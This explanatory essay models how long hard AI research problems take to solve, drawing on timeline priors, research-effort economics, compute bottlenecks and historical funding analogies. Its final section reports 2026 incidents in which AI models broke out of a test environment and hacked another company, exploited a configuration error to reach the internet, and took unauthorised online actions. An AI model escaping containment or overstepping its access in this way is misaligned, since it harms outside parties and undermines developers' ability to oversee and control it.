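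Researchers can change their approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who has a fixed amount of effort to spend at each moment and can pay to think of new approaches. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and flawed ones never succeed. Valid ones succeed at a rate that is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The researcher sees only whether an approach has succeeded, so a lack of success may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

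If the difficulty were known, the best plan would be to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, it is worth going back to old approaches. If the first two approaches fail, the problem is more likely to be hard, so the first may have been valid and only needed more time. The researcher should also become more patient, spending more effort on the existing approaches before adding each new one.

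We can also use the model to infer a problem's difficulty from failed attempts to solve it. In one of Wu's illustrations, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is as likely to be hard as easy. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 0.25 if it is hard. With these numbers, two units of failed effort on a single approach raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 73%. If the researcher had instead put one unit into each of two approaches and both had failed, the probability would have risen to 85%.

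With more failed effort on the single approach, the probability that the problem is hard comes back down. After ten units of failure it is 55%, and in the long run it returns to 50%. By then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty. A field that has concentrated on one approach for decades may therefore have learned a lot about that approach but very little about D.

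The exception is a problem that may be impossible. Wu shows that the researcher eventually stops looking for new approaches if the success rate on a hard problem is zero, but never stops if the rate is merely tiny. In Wu's model, each approach is either valid or flawed forever, which fits AI research imperfectly. Neural networks, for example, date from the 1950s but became the basis of modern AI only after 2010, when computers were far more powerful.

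### Applying the method to AGI itself

The most complete forecast of this type is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

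Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m) that the next m years fail too. For the 64 years to 2020 and the 16 years to 2036, that leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is absurd for AGI, and the answer changes if a trial is a day or thirty years. Davidson therefore chooses the first year's chance himself, by comparison with other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build. His central value is 1 in 300. The chance that 16 more years fail is then

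(299 + 64) / (299 + 64 + 16) = 363/379,

which leaves 4% for success. This is the Lindy calculation with α = 1 and 299 extra years of failure added to the record. Those extra years do most of the work. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 the answer is 9%, and with 1 in 1,000 it is 1.5%.

He then switches to research effort, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He estimates that AI research grew by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the compute used for the largest AI system instead gives 15%. His overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It combines these versions and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible.

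Compute has since grown faster than Davidson allowed for. His more aggressive projection has the largest training run costing $100 billion by 2036, with computing power a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. This implies growth of about 2.5 times a year, half the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Faster growth means more trials before 2036, but also that many more have already failed. In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson says his 8% estimate would fall to about 4% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028.

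One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson defends the method by saying that the trials are a convenient way to write down a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, so they need not be real, and that other ways would give similar results. That seems right, but the result then depends on the distribution he picked, and he describes his inputs as highly subjective.

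### Signs that a solution is or is not close

Anyone who has observed the field since 1956 knows much more than that AGI has not arrived. Cotton-Barratt points out that we can be practically certain that spending another $100 on fusion today won't solve it today, because we can see that too much is still missing. The Pareto prior does not allow for this, because its probability density is always highest just above the total invested so far, which implies that success could come at any minute.

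We can correct for this by moving the starting point. If researchers can tell that a solution will take at least four times the effort spent so far, they cannot succeed until total effort has quadrupled. If total effort doubles every two years, that takes four years, and the constant hazard begins after that. For α = 1, the median wait rises from two years to six. If yearly effort levelled off today, the quadrupling alone would take almost nine years.

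Knowing the structure of a problem can matter even more than knowing its history. In a comment on the tractability post, Cotton-Barratt describes logarithmic returns as essentially a prior for people who are ignorant, and gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Even so, going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, because neither amount could pay for getting a vaccine to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

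## How much time extra researchers, compute and money save

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that twice the effort gives twice the speed. In practice, researchers repeat each other's work, wait for earlier steps to finish and run short of compute. How much time extra resources save depends on which of these problems the researchers face.

### Independent attempts

The simplest way to use more money is to pay more teams to try. Suppose a team has a steady 5% chance per year of solving a problem, so that it needs 20 years on average. If N teams work independently and each has a yearly chance h, the average wait for the first success is

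1 / (N × h) years.

Ten teams therefore need two years instead of twenty. If they all stop when one succeeds, they do twenty team-years of work on average, the same as the single team, so the funder pays the same total but sooner.

Extra teams help because any one of them may happen to succeed early. Computer scientists use the same effect when they run many copies of a search program at once. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) uses the running times of single copies to predict the speedup for programs that search for a solution to a logical formula. With a hundred copies, the first will probably finish quickly if running times vary a lot, but hardly sooner than a single copy would if every run takes about the same time.

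Research teams usually need some minimum time as well. Suppose each team spends three years hiring people and building tools before it has any chance of success. If one team takes 23 years on average to succeed, the first success takes an average of five years with ten teams and 3.2 years with a hundred. The hundred teams do 320 team-years of work, 300 of which are spent on the same preparation.

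The formula fails completely when the teams share a false assumption, because then none of them can succeed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the approach they all use cannot work. A single team has a 24% chance of success within ten years and ten teams have a 60% chance, but even a hundred teams can't do better than 60%. If the ten teams relied on different assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being false, the chance that at least one team succeeds would be 93%. The leading AI companies all build on the transformer, so on a problem that transformers cannot solve, they may be closer to one independent team than to several.

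### Duplicated work

Even teams with a sound approach repeat each other's experiments. Economists summarise this loss with the parallelisation exponent, λ. If R is the effort per year, research speed is proportional to

R^λ.

With λ = 0.5, ten times the effort gives only 3.2 times the speed.

| λ | Speed with twice the effort | Speed with ten times the effort | Effort needed to double the speed |
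|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 32 times |

When λ is below 1, finishing sooner takes more total effort. With λ = 0.5, finishing in half the time takes four times the effort per year, or twice the effort in total. With λ = 0.2, it takes sixteen times the effort in total.

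Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and estimates for other research disagree. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates and found an average of only about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by the labour that goes into it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, see no consensus on λ and use 1 as their baseline. They measure research input as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which already gives less weight to less talented recruits if those recruits earn less. They expect λ to be lower over short periods than over long ones. A field that doubles its staff within a year has to take less suitable people and will duplicate more work than one that grows gradually. Some economists have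 considered values above 1, because researchers in a larger network can learn more from one another.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that when a field already spends heavily, doubling its spending may not double its research input, because the extra demand raises prices. If a field doubles its salary budget and salaries rise by 25%, it can employ 60% more researchers. With λ = 0.5, research goes about 26% faster. A single company can do better by hiring the best people away from its rivals, but the field as a whole gains much less from that.

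### Steps that have to wait

Some research steps cannot start until others have finished. People can't design an experiment around the result of an earlier one before they have that result. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work is serial in this sense and N times the effort speeds up the rest N-fold, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 20% of the work is serial, ten times the effort makes the work go 3.6 times as fast. A ten-year project would then take 2.8 years, including two years for the serial steps. More effort can't shorten those two years, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

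For a tenfold increase, this result is close to the 3.2 that the power law gives with λ = 0.5. For a thousandfold increase, Amdahl's law still gives just under five times the speed, while the power law gives 32. We therefore cannot determine from experience with moderate increases in effort which formula to use for very large ones.

Faster researchers can shorten the serial steps, but hiring more researchers does not. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore distinguishes serial from parallel acceleration of labour in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In a fourfold serial acceleration, every employee thinks, writes code and holds meetings four times as fast. In a fourfold parallel acceleration, the company has four times as many employees with similar skills and knowledge. Redwood considers parallel acceleration much less useful.

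### When researchers need compute

However fast they work, AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Economists describe such combinations with a production function called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With compute K and research labour L, the speed of research is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight of compute and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), known as the Cobb–Douglas function, in which more labour always helps but by less and less. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do.

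To find that limit, set compute to 1 and let labour grow without end. With ρ negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves only α inside the brackets. The ceiling on speed is therefore

α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so even an unlimited supply of researchers would make research only about 5.7 times as fast. The table shows how speed approaches the ceiling when α = 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

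| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last row is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the half of the work that extra labour cannot speed up.

The value of ρ matters little if labour grows only tenfold, since the speed is then between 2.4 and 3.2 for any ρ from −0.4 to 0, but it matters a great deal if labour grows a thousandfold, which would probably have to come from AI systems. The assumption of equal weights matters just as much. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if compute has a weight of 0.3, but only 2.4 if the weight is 0.7.

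### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu reason that a company trying to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and will shift further the more easily that input replaces the other. They therefore compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of compute relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute are good substitutes and that there is no ceiling.

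But researchers may need larger experiments as AI models get larger. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

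A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. They seem very ready to replace labour with compute. But suppose a near-frontier experiment also comes to need a hundred times as much compute. Each experiment is then ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet each researcher runs as many as before, so the companies seem unable to replace experiments with labour at all.

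Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate is right. The first has better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input. Both estimates rest on just 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number actually varied.

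Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also describes a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves it to future research.

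### The case against a low ceiling

Epoch AI had earlier taken a value for ρ of roughly −0.4 from a study that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that such figures are weak evidence about AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, while forecasts for AI extrapolate over several powers of ten. Most of the studies also look at short periods, and a factory that cannot use extra workers this year may reorganise to use them later. The studies also don't cover workers becoming smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its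 median one.

Davidson's most specific reply is that a fixed stock of compute doesn't fix the number of experiments. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't.

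This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and that may have made up for the missing experiments. Small experiments also may not be able to replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining (the main stage of training a language model) improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that estimate is right, researchers who work only with small models may miss some of the gains.

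Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. With more labour, researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which with equal weights means a ceiling of at least 32 times today's speed.

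### From faster labour to faster progress

For increases of less than about thirtyfold, Redwood Research considers the Cobb–Douglas function good enough and estimates research speed as

(serial speed of labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

If employees work four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But Redwood attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster employees do not enlarge. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

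2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3,

or about 1.75 times. At that pace, seven years of progress would take four.

Redwood is unsure of the exponents and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, the same fourfold acceleration gives about 1.3 and 2.1 times the progress, respectively. To double the pace of progress, labour would have to be about 5.3 times as fast under Redwood's central values, and about eight times as fast under its reading of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from its own AI model, and thought that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood doubts both claims and puts the actual gain nearer 1.55 times, which by its formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

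One can also estimate the exponents from budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money well, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning for research in general, where labour accounts for about 70% of costs, and so sets the exponent for cognitive labour at 0.7. Labour's share is smaller in AI, where researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Ten times the labour gives five times the research effort with an exponent of 0.7, but only 2.2 times with an exponent of one third. Redwood's exponent of 0.55 lies between these two.

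### Ideas that get harder to find

Redwood's figure is for the speed of progress at the moment when labour speeds up. It leaves out the fact that as researchers use up the easier ideas, the remaining ones may take more work. The economist Charles Jones put this effect and duplication into a single equation in 1995. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues use, it is the earlier equation for algorithmic efficiency with research effort, L, raised to the power λ, and A can stand for the level of any technology:

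dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, the same effort produces slower and slower growth as A rises, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the doubling before it. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In that case

(growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L) = λ / β.

Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r.

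Bloom and colleagues compared the two growth rates in several fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. That factor depends on which companies' research they count, and is 8 on their most conservative measure. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has dropped by almost half, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Years of life saved per clinical trial for cancer also fell sharply between 1985 and 2006, after rising in the decade before.

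Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1 and estimate β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the economy. At those values, each doubling of chip density took about 15% more work than the one before, while each doubling of the economy's productivity would take more than ten times as much work as the one before. Chip companies still needed many more researchers because chip density doubled so many times.

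One objection is to the word "harder", because whether ideas get harder to find depends on whether we measure progress in doublings or in absolute amounts. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore added vastly more transistors than a doubling in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people. For AI, the doublings are usually what matters, because forecasts tend to extrapolate measures that grow exponentially, such as the time horizon.

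Erdil and colleagues raise a more serious statistical problem. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data amount to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data are consistent with extra researchers having made no difference. If we accept on other grounds that they did make a difference, the estimate of r is fairly stable at about 0.25, compared with 0.32 in the original study.

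According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also find that steady growth requires more effort over time. For AI, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r about 1. But the published estimates they collect for algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold growth a year, so r could be from 0.4 to 2.1 if effort still triples. This range is still higher than the value for the economy as a whole, so AI researchers seem to get more progress from each increase in effort.

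We can estimate r from steady growth of this kind, but not λ. An r of 1 is equally consistent with λ and β both being 1 and with both being 0.2. A sudden tenfold increase in effort makes research ten times as fast if both are 1, but only 1.6 times as fast if both are 0.2. Progress can also jump without any such increase. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks.

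### Extra effort in a growing field

A one-time increase in effort saves less time when effort is already growing, as in the earlier example of doubled effort. If effort grows at a steady rate g and a funder multiplies it once by a factor m, the field eventually ends up about ln(m)/g years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The lead doesn't depend on λ, because duplication reduces what the one-time increase adds and what ordinary growth adds by the same proportion. For the problem of difficulty 100 in the earlier table, with effort starting at one unit and doubling every year, ten times the effort saves just over three years whether λ is 1 or 0.5. The solution arrives after 3.0 years instead of 6.1 if λ is 1, and after 7.2 years instead of 10.3 if λ is 0.5.

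The same reasoning applies to Redwood's example. Suppose a one-time change makes labour four times as fast, which makes research 2.15 times as fast, and effort otherwise triples every year. Algorithmic progress then ends up about eight months ahead of where it would have been. Progress is much faster at first, but it slows towards its old rate because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. For seven years of progress to happen in four, the speedup from faster labour would have to keep growing.

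Extra resources save far more time on a problem if effort on it has not been growing. With constant effort of one unit a year, the problem of difficulty 100 takes a century. Ten times the effort would cut that to about 32 years, even with λ = 0.5.

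## Whether investment moves to the problem that holds progress back

The calculations so far took the effort spent on each problem as given, but companies decide how to divide their staff and compute, and a problem's difficulty may affect that decision. If they put far more into a problem once it holds back overall progress, the effort it gets today is a poor guide to how long it will take to solve.

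### Why effort might follow the bottleneck

Solving a capability problem sooner brings AGI closer only if that problem would otherwise be the last one solved. A company that wants AGI therefore has much more reason to speed up work on a problem once that problem is the one delaying AGI.

Shifting existing research effort to one problem can also increase the work on it much faster than growing the whole budget can. Suppose a field does 100 units of research a year and gives 1% of it to a problem that takes 30 units to solve. The problem would take thirty years. Suppose instead that after three years companies realise the problem is holding them back and raise its share to 30%. The remaining 27 units then take about eleven months. Even if duplicated work means that thirty times the effort gives only 5.5 times the speed (λ = 0.5), the remaining work takes about five years, so the problem is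 solved after about eight years instead of thirty.

### The proposals held in reserve

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies this reasoning to new paradigms. He argues that large language models still improve when companies make them bigger, so the leading companies don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stopped working, he says, they would spend "a few months of confusion" trying out the proposals they already had. Once one worked, scaling would continue from where it had left off.

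He also answers the objection that a new paradigm would need years of development. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train very large models with it.

If Alexander is right, companies have put little effort into alternatives to language models, so the fact that none has overtaken them yet is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a better one. But the same neglect makes the estimate of "a few months" doubtful, because nobody has tested most of the reserve proposals at large scale, and methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. Even the simple-sounding idea behind o1 took two years of work, by Patel's count.

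The reserve of proposals also has to contain one that works. If companies have twenty proposals and each independently has a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If each has a 2% chance, that falls to 33%. If none works, the companies would have to look for new ideas, and the wait would again depend on the problem's difficulty.

A broader version of the argument includes investors. If a single research problem plausibly kept the companies from building AGI, they could raise money to hire people in every field that might help, including mathematics, neurobiology and philosophy. Most of the money might be wasted, but AGI would be valuable enough to justify spending it. If AGI were worth $10 trillion to a group of investors, raising their chance of getting it by even one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to them.

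Investment moves to the problem that holds progress back only if companies notice the problem and money can buy what is needed to solve it. Investors also have to keep investing after a disappointment, and the company that solves the problem has to profit before its rivals copy the solution.

### Noticing the bottleneck

The months of confusion Alexander describes begin when scaling "hits a wall", which everyone would notice. A gradual slowdown is harder to recognise. If each new model improves a little less than the last, a company may blame its data or mistakes in training and try again with more compute. It may also find partial fixes that keep its products improving while the underlying problem remains.

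Experts disagree about which problems are bottlenecks, and some expect present methods to be enough to reach AGI. If companies disagree too, they may spread their investment across several problems. This is useful when nobody knows which problem is the bottleneck, but it leaves less effort for the one that turns out to be solved last.

In the example above, when extra effort worked at full strength, the wait was 3.9 years, and companies spent three of those years noticing the problem. If they had needed ten years to notice it, the wait would have been nearly eleven. The more strongly effort responds to a bottleneck, the more the date depends on how soon people recognise the bottleneck.

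### What money can buy

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the standard example of a hard problem solved with heavy spending. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and by 1941 British and American scientists thought a bomb was feasible. From 1942 to 1945 the United States spent about $2 billion on the project (more than $30 billion in today's money) and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, about three years after the army took charge.

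Nobody knew in 1942 which way of producing the nuclear material would work best, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. This was much like trying every proposal in the reserve at once. But physicists already understood the basic reaction, and the project spent roughly nine tenths of its money on factories and materials, which a government can buy quickly.

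The American "war on cancer" began with much less knowledge. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years, from about $230 million to about $815 million (not adjusted for inflation). The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991, though some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976. The rate has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

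Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and biologists did not isolate the first human cancer gene until the early 1980s. The extra money helped pay for that biology, but in 1971 no amount of spending on factories could have produced a cure. A funder who measured progress only by cures would have seen almost no progress for many years.

AI research needs both kinds of input. Companies can buy chips and hire engineers, but they may be short of people who can tell which ideas deserve a large experiment. If so, a hiring spree raises those people's salaries more than it speeds up research. But much of the labour in AI research is engineering, and a company that can build and test ideas faster depends less on choosing the right one in advance. Developing a new paradigm would resemble building the bomb if the key idea already exists, and curing cancer if it doesn't, but nobody can know which until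 the idea works.

### When funders leave

Funders have also responded to hard problems in AI by withdrawing money. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American agencies, which had spent about $20 million on it, then cut off most of the funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the results of AI research in a report for the British government, which withdrew its support from most university groups. Such periods of reduced funding became known as AI winters.

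Another winter followed a boom in the 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme in 1983 that spent about $1 billion on advanced computing and AI over ten years. But it cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. In both periods, funders left because they could see that the problems were hard.

An AI winter can delay a solution considerably. The earlier problem of difficulty 100 takes 6.1 years to solve if effort keeps doubling annually, and 6.7 years if effort levels off in year 5. If disappointed funders instead cut effort by four fifths in year 5 and hold it at that level, the problem takes 13.6 years.

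Today's AI companies are less exposed to this than the laboratories of the 1970s, which depended on a few government agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues, and their customers would keep using existing models even if the next one was disappointing. But much of the planned spending on data centres depends on investors expecting further growth, and lenders may withdraw before customers do.

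A smaller total budget could leave more money for the problem that holds progress back. If a company spends 1% of its research budget on alternatives to its main approach, and a stall halves the budget but leads the company to spend 20% of what remains on alternatives, spending on them rises tenfold. A winter delays the solution only if the cut in total funding outweighs the shift towards the problem. The cut did outweigh the shift in the earlier winters, because funders gave up on the whole field.

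Self-driving cars show both responses. Google started its project in 2009, and in the mid-2010s several companies promised driverless cars by about 2020. In 2022, Bloomberg estimated that the industry had spent about $100 billion, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Google's project, now called Waymo, had the money to continue. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities.

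Large investment in self-driving cars did not make the optimistic forecasts come true, and most investors lost patience before the technology worked widely. But one company with a rich owner was enough to keep the work going. Alphabet could afford to wait for Waymo because self-driving was a small part of its business. A company that had borrowed heavily to build AGI would not be in that position.

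Sometimes a problem that holds progress back never gets the money it needs. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published several plans for fusion power, each with a different budget. With the largest budget, the planners expected a demonstration power plant around 1990, and with a moderate one, around 2005. With the smallest, they did not expect to build one at all. Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000, but oil prices then fell and fusion funding dropped below even the smallest of the 1976 budgets.

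Fusion power is evidence that a recognised problem can go underfunded for decades, at least when its solution has cheap substitutes. Planners made their dates for fusion conditional on budgets that the government never provided. We therefore can't tell whether the dates were right, although people often cite the fact that no fusion plant supplies customers today as proof that predictions about hard technologies fail. Power companies could burn coal and gas instead, but an AI company that lacked a capability its rival had would be under much more pressure to invest in it.

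### Results that rivals can copy

Even a company that expects to solve a problem may invest less in it if its rivals would share the benefit. Economists have long argued that firms underinvest in research for this reason. For example, Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Copying can also be quick. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model in January 2025 and described how it had trained it.

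*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a solution to X would earn $100 billion a year and the company that found it had the market to itself for four months, the head start would be worth about $33 billion. A $10 billion research programme would then pay for itself with a 30% chance of success, but not with a 10% chance. If the company could keep the whole first year's income, a 10% chance would be just enough.

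Copying therefore weakens the incentive to invest most for long shots, and a new paradigm may require long shots. It also encourages companies to wait for someone else to take the risk. A company can reduce both problems for itself by keeping its work secret, but other researchers then have to repeat that work. Copying clearly helps AGI arrive sooner in one way, because once anyone solves the problem, the rest of the field can soon build on the solution.

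### Benchmarks built to be hard

Results on AI benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, seem to support the idea that hard problems are solved quickly once companies concentrate on them. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are difficult for AI systems. Its latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems.

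| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | low single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the later ARC-AGI-3 score, and QbitAI (2026) gives the later FrontierMath score. Epoch AI had by then corrected the FrontierMath problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so that test's launch and later scores are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who inferred from the launch scores that these tests would last for decades would have been badly wrong.

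A solved benchmark is weaker evidence than a solved capability problem, partly because a benchmark makes the bottleneck unusually easy to see. Its fixed tasks and automatically calculated score give companies a clear target and a signal to train on. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a system can learn a job over a year the way an employee does.

The designers also choose tasks that existing systems fail. Such tasks may need a new idea, or only a little more of what companies are already doing, in which case they were never very hard. A system can also do well by methods that don't carry over to other work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with added software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference can't reflect a change in how well it handles unfamiliar problems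 in general.

AI systems quickly came to score well on these benchmarks, which is evidence against the claim that a task must be many years away because today's systems score near zero on it. It is much weaker evidence about how long companies would need to solve a problem that nobody has turned into a test.

### The training pauses of 2026

The argument so far is based on the assumption that companies with enough money will push ahead on capabilities as fast as they can. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of this work for reasons other than a lack of money.

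OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued. The new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

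In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after cutting off internet access and testing its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In mid-November it was still holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

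Anthropic also stopped some reinforcement learning in the summer after its AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It then delayed pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Amodei announced the delay on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The share sale had raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the company was not short of money.

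In early December, pretraining was still due to start in January 2027, though Amodei has said the delay will be longer if safety work is not far enough along. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

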